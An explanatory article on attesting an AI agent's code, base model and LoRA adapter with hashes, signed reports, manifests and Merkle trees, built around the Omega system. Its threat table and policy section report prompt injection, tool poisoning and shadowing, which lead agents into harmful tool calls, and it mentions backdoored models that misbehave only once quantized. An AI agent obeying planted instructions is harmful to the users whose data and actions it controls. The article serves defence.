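# Differential attestation of an AI agent's code, base model and LoRA adapters

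## What an agent is made of and what it means to attest it

In remote attestation, one computer obtains signed evidence of the software that another computer is running. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) overview by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a bank whose servers deal only with systems known to be in a good state. Differential attestation applies this procedure to AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and to act through tools. To save work, it measures each part of an agent once and reuses the stored result until that part changes.

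An agent usually has a program, which contains its control logic, and a base model, the large set of weights that does the language processing. Many agents also have a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a much smaller set of extra weights that specialises the base model for a task. Different organisations may supply these parts, and yet another may own the machines they run on. A user who sends confidential data to such an agent must, by default, trust the operator's claim about which program, base model and adapter handled it.

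### An agent with several suppliers

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono et al., 2025) describes a financial-compliance application in which an enterprise runs a compliance analyst, an agent that receives sensitive employee data and writes summaries. The enterprise wrote the agent's control logic and supplies its adapter, while the language model comes from an outside provider. The analyst also queries a second agent, which looks up auxiliary records and works with a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. Everything runs in a commercial cloud, so the cloud operator controls the host operating system, the storage, the network and the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical machine into virtual ones). Bodea and colleagues built a system called Omega for such agents, and they assume that all of this infrastructure may be hostile.

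The agent has to work on unencrypted data, so encrypting the data on its way to the cloud is not enough. Before sending anything, the enterprise wants to know that the cloud is running the enterprise's own code, not an altered copy that forwards each record elsewhere, and that the agent is using the model it chose with the current adapter attached.

An agent's identity includes more than its model. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish a model's identity, which lies in its weights, architecture and training history, from an agent's identity, which lies in its configuration, such as the system prompt, tools and credentials. Two agents on the same weights share a model-level identity but may behave quite differently. A LoRA adapter fits neither level neatly. It consists of weights, but whoever configures the agent chooses it and can exchange it while the base model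 stays loaded.

A scheme that records only the base model will therefore miss the adapter. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, Morand and Liu, 2026), an individual draft without formal standing at the IETF, defines entries for a hash of the model's weights and architecture, for the input policy and for a privacy parameter of the training. Its tables have no separate entry for an adapter, but the draft allows nested components with a digest each, so an implementer could probably include an adapter that way.

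### Digests and signatures

The basic tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length, whether a three-line script or a 16-gigabyte file, into a short output of fixed length called a digest. The same input always yields the same digest. Changing even one bit of the input produces a very different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that matches the digest of a given one. Bodea and colleagues use SHA-384, whose digests are 384 bits (48 bytes) long.

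A measurement is a component's digest, taken and recorded by trusted software or hardware. A reference value is the digest that the user expects for an approved component, either because the supplier published it or because the user computed it from an already vetted copy. An agent's manifest lists its components with their reference values and settings. Checking a component of any size means comparing its measurement with its reference value, both 48 bytes long. The comparison shows only whether the two are equal. *Principles of Layered Attestation* (Rowe, 2016) points out that a small change with no bearing on security can therefore make a component look corrupt.

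A digest does not show where it came from, so an operator who had replaced the adapter could send the digest of the right one. Whether this matters depends on who does the measuring. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulation in which it does not matter. A monitor compares an agent's model, its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved versions before the model runs. These unsigned comparisons happen within a single process, and a signature would add nothing to them because no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. It does matter in the compliance case, where the operator is such a party and produces the measurement on its own machines, and the enterprise reads it remotely.

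So the measurement needs a digital signature. The signer uses a private key to compute a signature from the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the private key, nobody can produce a valid signature for a different message. The remaining difficulty is keeping that key on the operator's premises but out of the operator's reach.

### Isolated hardware and the parties around it

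A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a machine whose memory the hardware isolates, so that even the machine's operator should be unable to read or alter it. A confidential virtual machine (confidential VM) is a TEE that holds a virtual computer with its own operating system. The processor technologies AMD SEV-SNP and Intel TDX each provide one. On its own, a confidential VM protects only the central processor's memory, but language models mostly run on graphics processors, where weights, prompts and answers would still be exposed to the operator. Omega therefore pairs the confidential VM with a confidential GPU, a graphics processor that also works as a TEE, and encrypts the traffic between the two.

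NVIDIA says it fuses a private signing key into each Blackwell graphics processor during manufacture, and that software, firmware and the host system never get access to it. This is the vendor's own description, and anyone who accepts the signature also accepts that description. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) acknowledges that hardware attestation still requires trust. The enterprise can stop relying on the cloud operator's honesty, but it must then rely on the chip makers' endorsements, key management and supply chains.

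Birkholz and colleagues supply the standard names for the parties:

- The attester is the system that produces evidence about itself. In the compliance case this is the confidential VM together with its GPU.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values and applies a policy to the result.
- The relying party acts on the verdict, for instance by sending the employee data or holding it back.
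- An endorser, typically a manufacturer, vouches for the attester's signing key and for its ability to take measurements. AMD and NVIDIA have this role for Omega's hardware.

Reference values come from whoever knows what the correct component is, so the model provider supplies them for the base model and the enterprise's own developers supply them for the code and the adapter. One organisation may hold several roles, and the enterprise could well be both verifier and relying party. A service may also have several relying parties. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (Li, Ma and Yan, 2026), the client and the adapter's owner each verify the service before releasing a secret. A policy can require one exact digest or accept any digest in a set, so an enterprise can approve two releases of an adapter at the same time.

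An attester's measuring component must be separate from the component it measures. Otherwise, a corrupted program could forge the evidence about itself.

### How a register accumulates a boot sequence

Many pieces of software load before an agent starts, and secure hardware has little room for storing digests. A measurement register condenses the sequence into one value. Rowe describes the registers of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security processor present in many commodity computers; Omega uses a virtual TPM, a software counterpart that runs inside the confidential VM. No program can write a value of its choice into such a register. The only way to change it is to extend it:

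R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function, m is the digest of the component that is about to start, and the sign ‖ joins two strings end to end. Suppose that the register begins at a publicly known value R₀ and that the machine loads firmware, then an operating-system kernel, then the orchestrator, the program that launches and supervises agents:

R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ m_firmware)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ m_kernel)

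R₃ = H(R₂ ‖ m_orchestrator)

The value R₃ depends on all three digests and their order. A verifier who has the list of digests repeats the three steps and compares the result with the R₃ in the signed report. If someone had swapped the kernel, R₂ and therefore R₃ would differ. The attacker could not restore the expected value by extending the register again, because that would require finding an input that hashes to a value fixed in advance.

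The chain's first link must not depend on software to measure it. In Omega, the processor hardware measures the trusted monitor before the confidential VM starts and puts its digest directly in the hardware's report. The monitor is a small program with the highest privileges in the VM. It then loads the firmware, the firmware loads the kernel, and the virtual TPM records the digest of each as it loads. Bodea and colleagues ran their performance tests without this trusted boot, so for now the chain counts only as a design.

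Rowe proves a theorem that supports measuring a system from the bottom up, with deeper components measured before the shallower ones that depend on them. If an attacker has corrupted a component and no measurement shows a fault, the attacker must have either corrupted one of that component's dependencies recently, after that dependency was measured, or corrupted something deeper still. Both are hard to do. The theorem assumes that an uncorrupted measurer in an uncorrupted environment always recognises a corrupted target, but real measurements do not always do so.

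Who can extend the register matters as much as how its value is computed. In one of Rowe's examples, every component may extend the same register, and an attacker corrupts a virus checker near the top of the system. The corrupted checker extends the register with exactly the digests that genuine measurements would have produced, so the signed result looks correct. Therefore, neither an AI agent's code nor anything it can control can be allowed to write the agent's measurements.

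### How a nonce enters the report

An attestation report is authenticated evidence of measurements, and the chain of authentication leads back to a key in the hardware. A genuine report can still be out of date. The operator could save one on Monday, install a different adapter on Tuesday and answer every later request with Monday's report. To prevent this the verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number, and the signer includes it in what it signs. The signed statement of a TPM, known as a quote, then has this form:

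Quote = Sign(private key; nonce, register names, register values)

A confidential VM's report has a field for outside data, which the hardware signs together with its own measurements. Omega's attestation service puts the user's nonce, a digest of the GPU's report and a digest of the encrypted channel's public key in this field, so one signature covers all three. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* traces the same pattern to Intel's earlier SGX technology and calls it standard.

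If the report contains the nonce that the verifier sent, the device signed the report after the verifier sent the nonce. The measurements may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues note that a device may take its measurements at boot, store them and sign them only when a verifier requests them, in which case the signer must ensure that the values still hold. They regard some flexibility in this timing as key to reusing evidence, especially where producing it takes substantial resources, and differential attestation depends on that flexibility.

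### What a LoRA adapter adds to the weights

A language model consists largely of weight matrices, grids of numbers by which the model multiplies its inputs. Full fine-tuning retrains all of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed to freeze each original matrix W₀ and to train only an addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The product BA has the same shape as W₀, so the two can be added. The constant α and the rank r together determine how much weight BA has in the sum. Training starts with B at zero, so the adapted model is at first exactly equivalent to the base model and moves away from it as B and A change.

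The saving comes from storing B and A in place of a full matrix of changes. That takes r(d + k) numbers where the full matrix takes d × k, a count that *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) also sets out. For one matrix of 4096 by 4096 at rank 16, the adapter has

16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 parameters,

against 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 in the matrix itself, or 0.78%. An adapter for a whole model can be smaller still in proportion, because its maker may leave many matrices alone. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3, a model of 175 billion parameters, at rank 4. The file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred specialised models would then need about 354 gigabytes of storage in total, where a hundred full copies would need 35 terabytes.

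Because of this arithmetic, one base model often serves many adapters, which makes it attractive to reuse the base model's measurement. But a digest of A and B alone does not determine W, because the same two matrices give a different W if α changes or if W₀ is another model. When α is zero, the adapter has no effect. A manifest therefore has to specify the base model and the scale along with the adapter. Hu and colleagues also mention that an operator can compute W once and keep only the merged matrices, which speeds up the model but leaves no separate adapter in memory to measure.

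### What "differential" means

In tests by Bodea and colleagues, attesting the model took 15.6 seconds, far too long to repeat for every question when the agent's model has not changed. Their protocol relies on layered measurements that "calculate only newly added components (hence differential)".

Let C be the set of components that a report on an agent has to cover, and let K be the members of C whose measurements the attestation service already holds in protected memory. The service hashes only the members of C that are not in K and stores the new digests. It then issues a report that contains the nonce and the digests of every member of C, old and new, so the user loses no coverage. Evidence about the hardware and the shared runtime forms a separate report, the platform attestation, which an Omega user checks once before sending any requests. NVIDIA likewise describes attestation of its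 GPUs as typically a one-time event at startup.

Reuse is sound as long as nobody outside the attestation service can alter the stored digests and the component in use is still the copy that the service hashed. If an attacker can swap the model between measurement and use, the service will keep reporting the original model's digest. This interval is the check-to-use gap, known in security as TOCTOU ("time of check to time of use").

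Differential attestation identifies which component has changed by comparing each component's digest with its reference value. A mismatch does not reveal the size or direction of the change. The service never subtracts one version's weights from another's, so "differential" does not refer to a difference between two sets of weights, as (α/r)BA is in LoRA. Subtracting the digests would not help either, because the digests of two almost identical files are no more alike than those of two unrelated files.

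*Composable Attestation* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which an update requires fresh attestation only of the changed components and their link to the rest of the system. The scheme then combines the new proof cryptographically with the old one. Omega instead keeps ordinary digests in a protected store and generates a new report from them, which is simpler but requires more trust in the software that guards the store.

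### An example in two versions

A simplified compliance analyst agent, for example, has three components. The code image contains the agent's program and its libraries. The base model has 8 billion 16-bit parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each. The adapter has 27.3 million parameters of the same precision and takes up about 55 megabytes, roughly a third of one per cent of the base model's size.

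In version 2 the enterprise retrains the adapter and changes nothing else. The letters in the table stand for digests.

| Component | Size | Version 1 | Version 2 | Work when version 2 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code image | varies | C1 | C1 | reuse the stored digest |
| Base model | about 16 GB | M1 | M1 | reuse the stored digest |
| Adapter | about 55 MB | L1 | L2 | hash the new file once |

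When version 1 first runs, the attestation service has no stored digests, so it hashes all three components. When version 2 arrives, the service already has C1 and M1 and hashes only the new 55-megabyte adapter. The report for version 2 still contains all three digests, C1, M1 and L2. If a verifier's manifest still lists L1 as the only reference value for the adapter, the verifier finds a mismatch in that component alone and rejects the report. Once the enterprise has approved the new adapter and added L2 to the manifest, the same report passes. The change from L1 to L2 doesn't show whether retraining altered one weight or all 27.3 million.

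## Choosing what to measure

The three digests in the example don't cover a system prompt or tool descriptions that the agent loads from elsewhere at startup, so they would not reveal a change to either. A useful list of components to measure therefore starts with who could change the agent and what each of them could change.

### Who could change the agent

The cloud operator starts the confidential VM, so it can boot an altered image, but the boot measurements would reveal the change. The operator can also save money by running a smaller model while charging for the one the customer chose. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, calls this silent substitution. A digest of the base weights reveals the substitution even if the model's name is unchanged. In a sample program by Bodea and colleagues, an agent selects its model and adapter with the strings "llama-3-70b"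 and "coordinator-lora". A digest of that program covers the two names but not the files they refer to.

Weights are usually stored on disks outside the protected memory. A compromised storage server or a faulty disk can return altered weights. An encrypted connection protects a download only until the connection ends, as Sharif points out, so it does not solve this problem. The digest of the base model or the adapter reveals the alteration, as long as the attestation service computes the digest from the bytes that arrived in protected memory.

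In the compliance case the enterprise wrote its own agent, but many users rent one from an agent provider, who may retrain the adapter or edit the system prompt without telling anyone. The adapter's digest reveals retraining. In the sample program the prompt is a string inside the code, so the digest of the code image reveals edits to it. If the provider instead loads the prompt from a database at startup, that digest doesn't cover it, and the prompt needs its own entry.

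An outsider can replace a tool. Agents often reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which each tool server sends descriptions of its tools and the agent passes them to the language model. An attacker can hide instructions in a description (tool poisoning) or set up a tool that passes for a legitimate one (shadowing). A digest of the tool definitions reveals a changed description, but it doesn't cover the program behind the description, which usually runs on someone else's server and would need its own attestation.

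Honest mistakes can make the comparison fail just as an attack would, for example if an engineer deploys last month's adapter or pairs the model with a tokenizer from another release. But if somebody approves the wrong adapter and lists its digest in the manifest, every later check will pass.

### What attestation leaves to other defences

Bodea and colleagues list 16 attacks on cloud agents together with Omega's defence against each. The last column sorts these defences by type.

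| Attacker | Attack | Omega's defence | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Read the VM's memory | Confidential VM | Isolation |
| Cloud provider | Read the GPU's memory | Confidential GPU | Isolation |
| Cloud provider | Let a device access the VM's memory directly | Confidential VM | Isolation |
| Cloud provider | Launch a compromised VM | Omega attestation | Attestation |
| Cloud provider | Manipulate data entering or leaving | Protocol encryption | Encryption |
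| Model provider | Backdoor in the model | Model attestation | Attestation |
| Co-located agent | Read another agent's data | Sandboxing | Isolation |
| Co-located agent | Read the language models | Sandboxing | Isolation |
| Outsider | Shadow an MCP server | Server attestation | Attestation |
| Outsider | Shadow a tool | Tool attestation | Attestation |
| Outsider | Poison a tool | Tool attestation | Attestation |
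| Outsider | Extract private data | Policy | Policy |
| Outsider | Trigger repeated tool calls | Policy | Policy |
| Outsider | Reach forbidden files | Policy | Policy |
| Outsider | Gain privileges | Policy | Policy |
| Outsider | Derail the agent's plan | Policy and user approval | Policy |

Attestation handles five of the 16, and some of those five need qualification. Model attestation stops anyone from substituting a backdoored model for the approved one, but it doesn't detect a backdoor already in the approved weights, because their digest still matches. The three entries for tools and servers are supported only by Omega's design. Bodea and colleagues list the platform, the agent code, the models, the adapters and the user's inputs as what their protocol measures, but not external tools. They also left poisoning and shadowing out of their attack tests, arguing that Omega prevents both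 by design.

The isolation entries depend indirectly on attestation, because the platform attestation is a remote user's only way to know that the machine is a confidential VM. The sandboxing entries are not yet fully built, because the prototype lacks the hardware privilege levels meant to keep agents away from the more privileged software.

The policy entries concern agents that would pass every digest check. Their code, model and adapter are genuine, but the text they read contains an attack, such as hidden instructions on a web page. Omega's policies are rules that a program outside the agent applies to every tool call, for instance that the agent may buy only one item. Bodea and colleagues tested them with 20 prompts per type of attack, averaged over ten runs. Without policies, the planted instructions led the model to make the harmful call in 98% of cases. With policies the rate was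 zero, although for derailed plans this relies on the user refusing to confirm the action. They had written each policy with the attack in mind, so the test does not show how well policies work against unforeseen attacks. The policies also restored only part of the agent's usefulness. The model made the correct tool call for 99% of prompts normally, 71.2% under attack, and 81% under attack with policies.

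### The manifest of the compliance analyst

If an enterprise bundled its whole agent into one archive with a single digest, the service would have to hash 16 gigabytes again whenever someone edited a sentence of the system prompt. Listing the components as separate manifest entries avoids this. The earlier example had three components for simplicity, but a fuller manifest for the same agent has ten entries.

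| Entry | Content for the compliance analyst | Source of the reference value |
|---|---|---|
| Code image | Control logic and the container around it | Enterprise |
| Dependencies | Exact versions of all libraries and of the inference engine | Enterprise's build records |
| System prompt | Standing instructions, such as never to quote salaries | Enterprise |
| Tool definitions | Descriptions of each tool and of the record-lookup agent | Enterprise, after review |
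| Tokenizer | The table that turns text into numbers | Model provider |
| Chat template | The script that joins instructions and messages into one text | Model provider |
| Base weights | 8 billion parameters in 16-bit format, about 16 GB | Model provider |
| Adapter weights | The matrices A and B, about 55 MB | Enterprise |
| Adapter scale and targets | α = 64, r = 32, four attention matrices in each of 32 layers | Enterprise |
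| Decoding settings | Temperature 0.2, at most 512 tokens per answer | Enterprise |

Libraries get their own entry, even though the code image already contains most of them, because the inference engine, the program that runs the language model, may be separate, and because some agents download packages at startup. Sharif mentions a compromised Python package with 97 million monthly downloads that intercepted credentials for AI services in March 2026. An agent that fetched such a package after it was measured would still show the right code digest.

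The tokenizer is small, but the model depends on it completely. The model was trained with each number standing for a particular piece of text. If someone swaps two entries in the tokenizer's table, the model receives one word where the user wrote another.

The adapter's settings are short enough for the manifest to list the values themselves. They also allow a check on its size. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, two of the four attention matrices in each layer are 4096 by 4096 and the other two are 4096 by 1024. At rank 32 the adapter has

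32 × [2 × 32 × (4096 + 4096) + 2 × 32 × (4096 + 1024)] = 27,262,976 parameters,

which is the 27.3 million of the example. The target layers matter as much as the scale. Every layer has the same dimensions, so a loader could attach the matrices for layer 5 to layer 6, or skip half of the layers, without changing a byte of the adapter file.

Decoding settings control how the program picks each next token (a word or part of a word) from the model's scores. If token i has score z_i, a program with temperature T chooses it with probability

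p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T).

Suppose the model gives "compliant" a score of 2 and "suspicious" a score of 1, with no other candidates. At a temperature of 1, the analyst writes "suspicious" 27% of the time, and at 0.2, less than 1% of the time. In Omega, an agent's request to the model has only two arguments, the prompt and the maximum number of tokens, so the temperature must come from the model service's configuration, which the digest of the agent's code does not cover.

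Some things that shape an answer, such as the user's question and the documents the agent retrieves, cannot have a reference value because nobody knows them in advance. Omega measures the user's input and the result for each request.

### Two omissions that leave every digest intact

Suppose the enterprise does not measure the chat template. A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence, and the template determines the order of the parts and the markers between them. If someone edits the template so that it skips the system prompt, the digest of the prompt file still matches, as do those of the code, the base weights and the adapter. But the model never receives the instruction about salaries, so salaries may appear in the summaries.

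This omission is common. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers often sign only some of their files, such as the weights or the container image, while people keep changing templates and metadata afterwards. The paper's attack depends on this gap. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would rule out the attack, but public model hubs rarely do this.

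The second omission is the numerical format. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. A simple version picks a step size s and replaces each weight w with

ŵ = s × round(w/s).

Quantization with s = 0.01 rounds the weights 0.013 and 0.017 to 0.01 and 0.02. An 8-bit copy of the analyst's base model takes about 8 gigabytes and a 4-bit copy about 4, so an operator has a reason to prefer these smaller copies. Some inference engines can convert the weights as they load them. If the attestation service hashes the 16-bit file and the engine then converts it to 4 bits, the report contains M1, the digest the model provider published, but the GPU computes with the converted weights. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about this mismatch in the supply of quantized models.

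Quantization can do more than slightly reduce a model's quality. Sharif describes attacks in which a model looks harmless at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized. The draft gives a success rate of 88.7% for such attacks but does not identify the study behind the figure. To guard against them, the manifest can forbid conversion at load time or list the digest of the converted weights. Bodea and colleagues ran their agent tests on an 8-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B, which could not be verified against the digest of Meta's 16-bit files. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) states that every round of fine-tuning, quantization or pruning requires a new measurement and a new signature.

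### Publishers' signatures

The model provider's reference values must be protected from alteration on their way to the enterprise. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. The publisher's software hashes every file of a model, lists the digests and signs the list. The signature is stored in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged. One signature can cover weights, configuration files, tokenizers and datasets. The publisher may sign with a company certificate, a bare key, or Sigstore, a service that ties signatures to a login identity so that the publisher doesn't have to manage a long-lived key.

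A buyer has to check who signed a model as well as whether the signature is valid, because an attacker can alter a model and sign it with their own key. IBM signs its Granite models, a feature it still calls experimental, and tells users to verify that the signature belongs to a particular IBM address. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 and publishes the certificate for checking them. Google's model hub Kaggle has tried signing models automatically during upload, according to OpenSSF.

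*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) finds that publishers sign their models, but that nothing automatically enforces signature verification when a server downloads a model to run it. Attestation can enforce it if the reference values come from the signed list. The standard's usual example of a hash function is SHA-256, but Omega uses SHA-384, which gives an unrelated digest of the same file. The enterprise would therefore verify the signature on its own copy once, compute SHA-384 digests from that copy, and put those in the manifest.

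### Provenance and the gate before deployment

A signature shows who published a file but not how they made it. A provenance statement adds that history. Under SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, the statement records who or what ran the build, the build's instructions and parameters, and the digests of its dependencies, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains. The enterprise can use this record to trace the digest of the analyst's code image back to a reviewed version of the source code.

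Models have no equally settled equivalent. The abstract of a talk at an OpenSSF conference on 6 October (OpenSSF, 2026) says that established provenance frameworks still do not cover models. It lists several gaps, including scattered records of a model's origins, training environments that nobody can verify, unsigned models, and pipeline histories that someone could rewrite unnoticed.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks every model, adapter, dataset and package before it enters a trusted environment. Publishers would supply training claims (data, code, software environment and hyperparameters) and release claims (file format, any embedded code, scan results and the permissions the artifact needs). A signature ties the claims to the artifact's digest, so a publisher cannot pass off one adapter's clean scan as another's. The gate verifies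 the evidence, runs its own scans, and allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact.

In their worked case, a model from a public hub arrives without a signer's identity, in a file format that can run code while it loads. The gate quarantines the model and records what is missing. If the organisation also has a sandbox and the model tries to contact an outside server there, the gate can block it. In the compliance case, the enterprise could add an adapter's digest to the manifest only after the gate has let the adapter through.

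The proposal is a four-page position paper with no results so far. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against a compromised package, malicious files from a model hub and backdoored models. They would measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule fires, so a step would count even if the gate then let the artifact in. But they also intend to record the gate's decisions, delays and false alarms. They accept that static scans cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

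### A proposal for the whole life of a model

Sharif's draft would link all these records in one chain. In order, they cover the training data, the finished weights, optionally the quantized version, the deployment, and each answer the model produces. Every record carries a signature and the hash of the one before it. A user could start from a single answer and follow the hashes back to the training data.

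The quantization record is the most directly relevant to the manifest. It links the digest of the converted file to that of the original and gives the amount by which the weights in each layer changed, so that a verifier can reject unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but a model whose harmful behaviour emerges from ordinary rounding would pass because its errors would be of ordinary size.

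The draft relies heavily on the provider's honesty. The provider holds the keys that sign the chain, so if it silently substituted a cheaper model, it could also sign a false record of the deployed weights. The draft discusses attackers who steal the root key but not a dishonest owner. The deployment record has a field for hardware evidence, which is the only evidence that could reveal a false record. The chain also has no record for a LoRA adapter, system prompt or chat template, so the compliance analyst would need its own manifest in any case.

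Sharif, who works at CyberSecAI, submitted the draft as an individual, and it is not an IETF standard. The first version is dated 31 March 2026 and was set to expire on 2 October. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites an August revision, still under Sharif's name. Internet-Drafts are valid for at most six months, so that revision expires in early 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

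## Measuring the code and the base model

To use a reference value, the verifier needs a measurement from the machine that runs the agent. Code is hard to measure because much of it loads after the machine boots, and the base model is hard to measure because it is large.

### What the boot measurements cover

Measured boot covers the software that loads before any agent, up to and including the orchestrator. Recording an altered kernel's measurement in a register doesn't stop the kernel from running, so Omega's trusted monitor also contains reference values for the firmware and kernel, and the boot continues only if the measurements match.

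The compliance analyst's code stays in an external registry until the first user request, when Omega fetches and measures it. Model weights also load after boot. Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs language models on confidential hardware, describes this as the main limit of ordinary attestation, which measures a machine's state at launch but not what it reads from disk afterwards. Li and colleagues likewise note that approving the software does not establish which model bytes and adapter states the inference engine accepts.

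A code image is easier to attest if it is read-only, because its digest then stays the same for as long as it is in use. A running agent writes logs, caches and notes. If it writes them into its own image, the digest changes soon after startup, and the verifier can't tell a new log entry from a patched library without inspecting the files. This changing data therefore has to be stored elsewhere. Omega keeps an agent's long-term memory in an encrypted log outside the image and numbers the entries with a trusted counter, so that the storage server can't pass off an old state as the current one.

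### Logging files that load after boot

For agents that need files not contained in a fixed image, the Linux kernel has the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which logs files as they load. According to *IMA and EVM Concepts* in the IMA documentation, when a program opens or executes a file, the kernel checks whether a policy rule applies to it, such as one covering all executables. If a rule applies, the kernel hashes the file's contents, appends the hash to a log and extends a TPM register with it, usually register 10. The log's first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which links the log to the measurements taken before the operating system started.

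The TPM signs the register, not the log, so the verifier checks the log against the signed value, as it does for the boot sequence. Files may load in a different order on every run, so no single register value can serve as the reference, and the verifier then has to judge each entry individually. The entries can reveal an unapproved program, an outdated release of an approved one, or a file with an unexpected name.

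Much like differential attestation, IMA saves work by keeping a table of the digests it has already recorded and not measuring the same contents again. A companion feature, appraisal, denies access to a file whose digest or signature is wrong.

IMA measures a file when a program first accesses it, so it doesn't detect a later change to the copy in memory. Writable files cause two more problems. If one program has a file open for writing while another opens it for reading, the contents can change during hashing. If a program opens a file for writing after IMA has measured it, the logged digest may soon be out of date. IMA logs both cases as violations, so the verifier knows that the entry is unreliable but not what the file contained.

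### Code that an interpreter reads

Developers often write agents in Python, and IMA's checks on executables miss much of that code. The kernel checks a script that is started directly, as `./agent.py`, but if someone types `python agent.py`, it checks only the Python interpreter, which then opens the script as data. A proposal on Python's discussion forum, *Adding support for Linux IMA and Linux executability secure bits*, points out that imported modules and code typed on the command line go unchecked in the same way. The Linux Plumbers Conference's *Closing the script execution control gap* (2024) explains that the kernel controls access to files and other resources, but the interpreter executes the script without reference to the system's security policy. Linux 6.14 added settings and a flag that let an interpreter have the kernel check a script first, but they only help with interpreters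 that use them.

A broader IMA rule can measure every file that a program opens for reading. This covers scripts and modules, but it also fills the log with entries for harmless data files. It still misses code that never exists as a file. An agent may download a plug-in, or have its language model write a program, and run it straight from memory. This neither changes C1 nor adds the new code's digest to the log.

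The enterprise can reduce the problem by building the interpreter, the Python modules and all approved plug-ins into the read-only image, where C1 covers them. It might also mark the writable volume as non-executable. Linux would then refuse `./plugin.py` but still allow `python plugin.py`. Omega gives agents no direct network access and routes every outside message through the platform, so a policy can block a download. However, a reply from a permitted tool could still contain text that the agent then executes as code.

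### One digest or a tree of digests

The simplest measurement of the base model is a flat digest, a single hash of all 16 gigabytes. Functions such as SHA-384 process the input block by block, and each step needs the output of the previous one, so the work can't be divided among processor cores. If the digest is wrong, it also doesn't show where in the model the fault lies.

A Merkle tree solves both problems by hashing the parts separately and then hashing the digests together in pairs. Suppose the model provider delivers the analyst's base model in four files, or shards, of about 4 gigabytes each, with digests h₁ to h₄. The tree has two more levels:

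h₁₂ = H(h₁ ‖ h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃ ‖ h₄)

root = H(h₁₂ ‖ h₃₄)

With SHA-384, the root is 48 bytes long, like a flat digest, and depends on every bit of the model. Suppose a faulty disk alters shard 3. This changes h₃, h₃₄ and the root, but not the other four digests. A verifier who has the reference tree as well as the root can trace the change down the tree. The roots differ, so the verifier compares h₁₂ and h₃₄ with their reference values. h₁₂ matches, so shards 1 and 2 are unchanged. h₃₄ differs, so the verifier compares h₃ and h₄ with their reference values and finds that only shard 3 has changed.

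That took five comparisons. With only four shards, a plain list of four digests would have been just as quick, but a tree is faster when there are many parts. Splitting the 16-gigabyte model into blocks of 4,096 bytes would give 3,906,250 blocks, and a tree of pairs over them would have 22 levels below the root. Finding one altered block would then take at most 45 comparisons, whereas a list could take millions.

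The tree also lets a verifier check one shard without reading the other 12 gigabytes. To check shard 3 against the root, the verifier needs only that shard and the digests h₄ and h₁₂. It computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root. If the provider replaces shard 3, the attestation service has to recompute three of the seven digests, and only h₃ requires reading a large file.

A Merkle root and a flat digest of the same model are calculated differently, so they are not interchangeable. Merkle roots also differ if their trees use different block sizes. The manifest therefore has to specify the method along with the value.

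### Checking at start-up or on every read

A service that hashes the whole model at start-up finishes checking it before the model answers its first question. But if the service reads the file once to hash it and again to load it, an operator who controls the disk can return the right bytes the first time and different bytes the second. To prevent this, the service can copy the file into protected memory, then hash and load that copy.

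The alternative is to verify each block whenever a program reads it. In Linux, the kernel component dm-verity does this for read-only volumes. Someone computes a hash tree over the volume in advance and gives the kernel the root. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity*, the kernel checks each requested block against the tree, up to the root, and the read fails if the check fails. The tree can be stored on the untrusted disk because a forged digest would fail the check one level up, so only the root needs outside protection. The Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* describes a related component that applies the same method to individual files.

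In dm-verity, each node of the tree is normally a 4,096-byte block that holds 128 SHA-256 digests of 32 bytes each. For the analyst's base model, such a tree needs four levels of nodes, compared with 22 for a binary tree.

If the service hashes the model at start-up, the report contains a digest of the model it read. With dm-verity, the report shows that the kernel has a particular root hash and will reject any block that doesn't match it. The machine may sign this report before reading any weights. If the disk holds the wrong model, the server fails while loading it.

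The measurement has to cover dm-verity's options as well as its root hash, because an operator could otherwise leave the root hash unchanged and switch off enforcement. The `ignore_corruption` option makes dm-verity log a bad block and deliver it anyway. The `check_at_most_once` option makes it verify each block only on the first read, which saves work but misses changes made to the block after that.

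### Modelwrap

Tinfoil built a tool called Modelwrap on dm-verity to show customers which model is answering them. The company's own account describes three stages.

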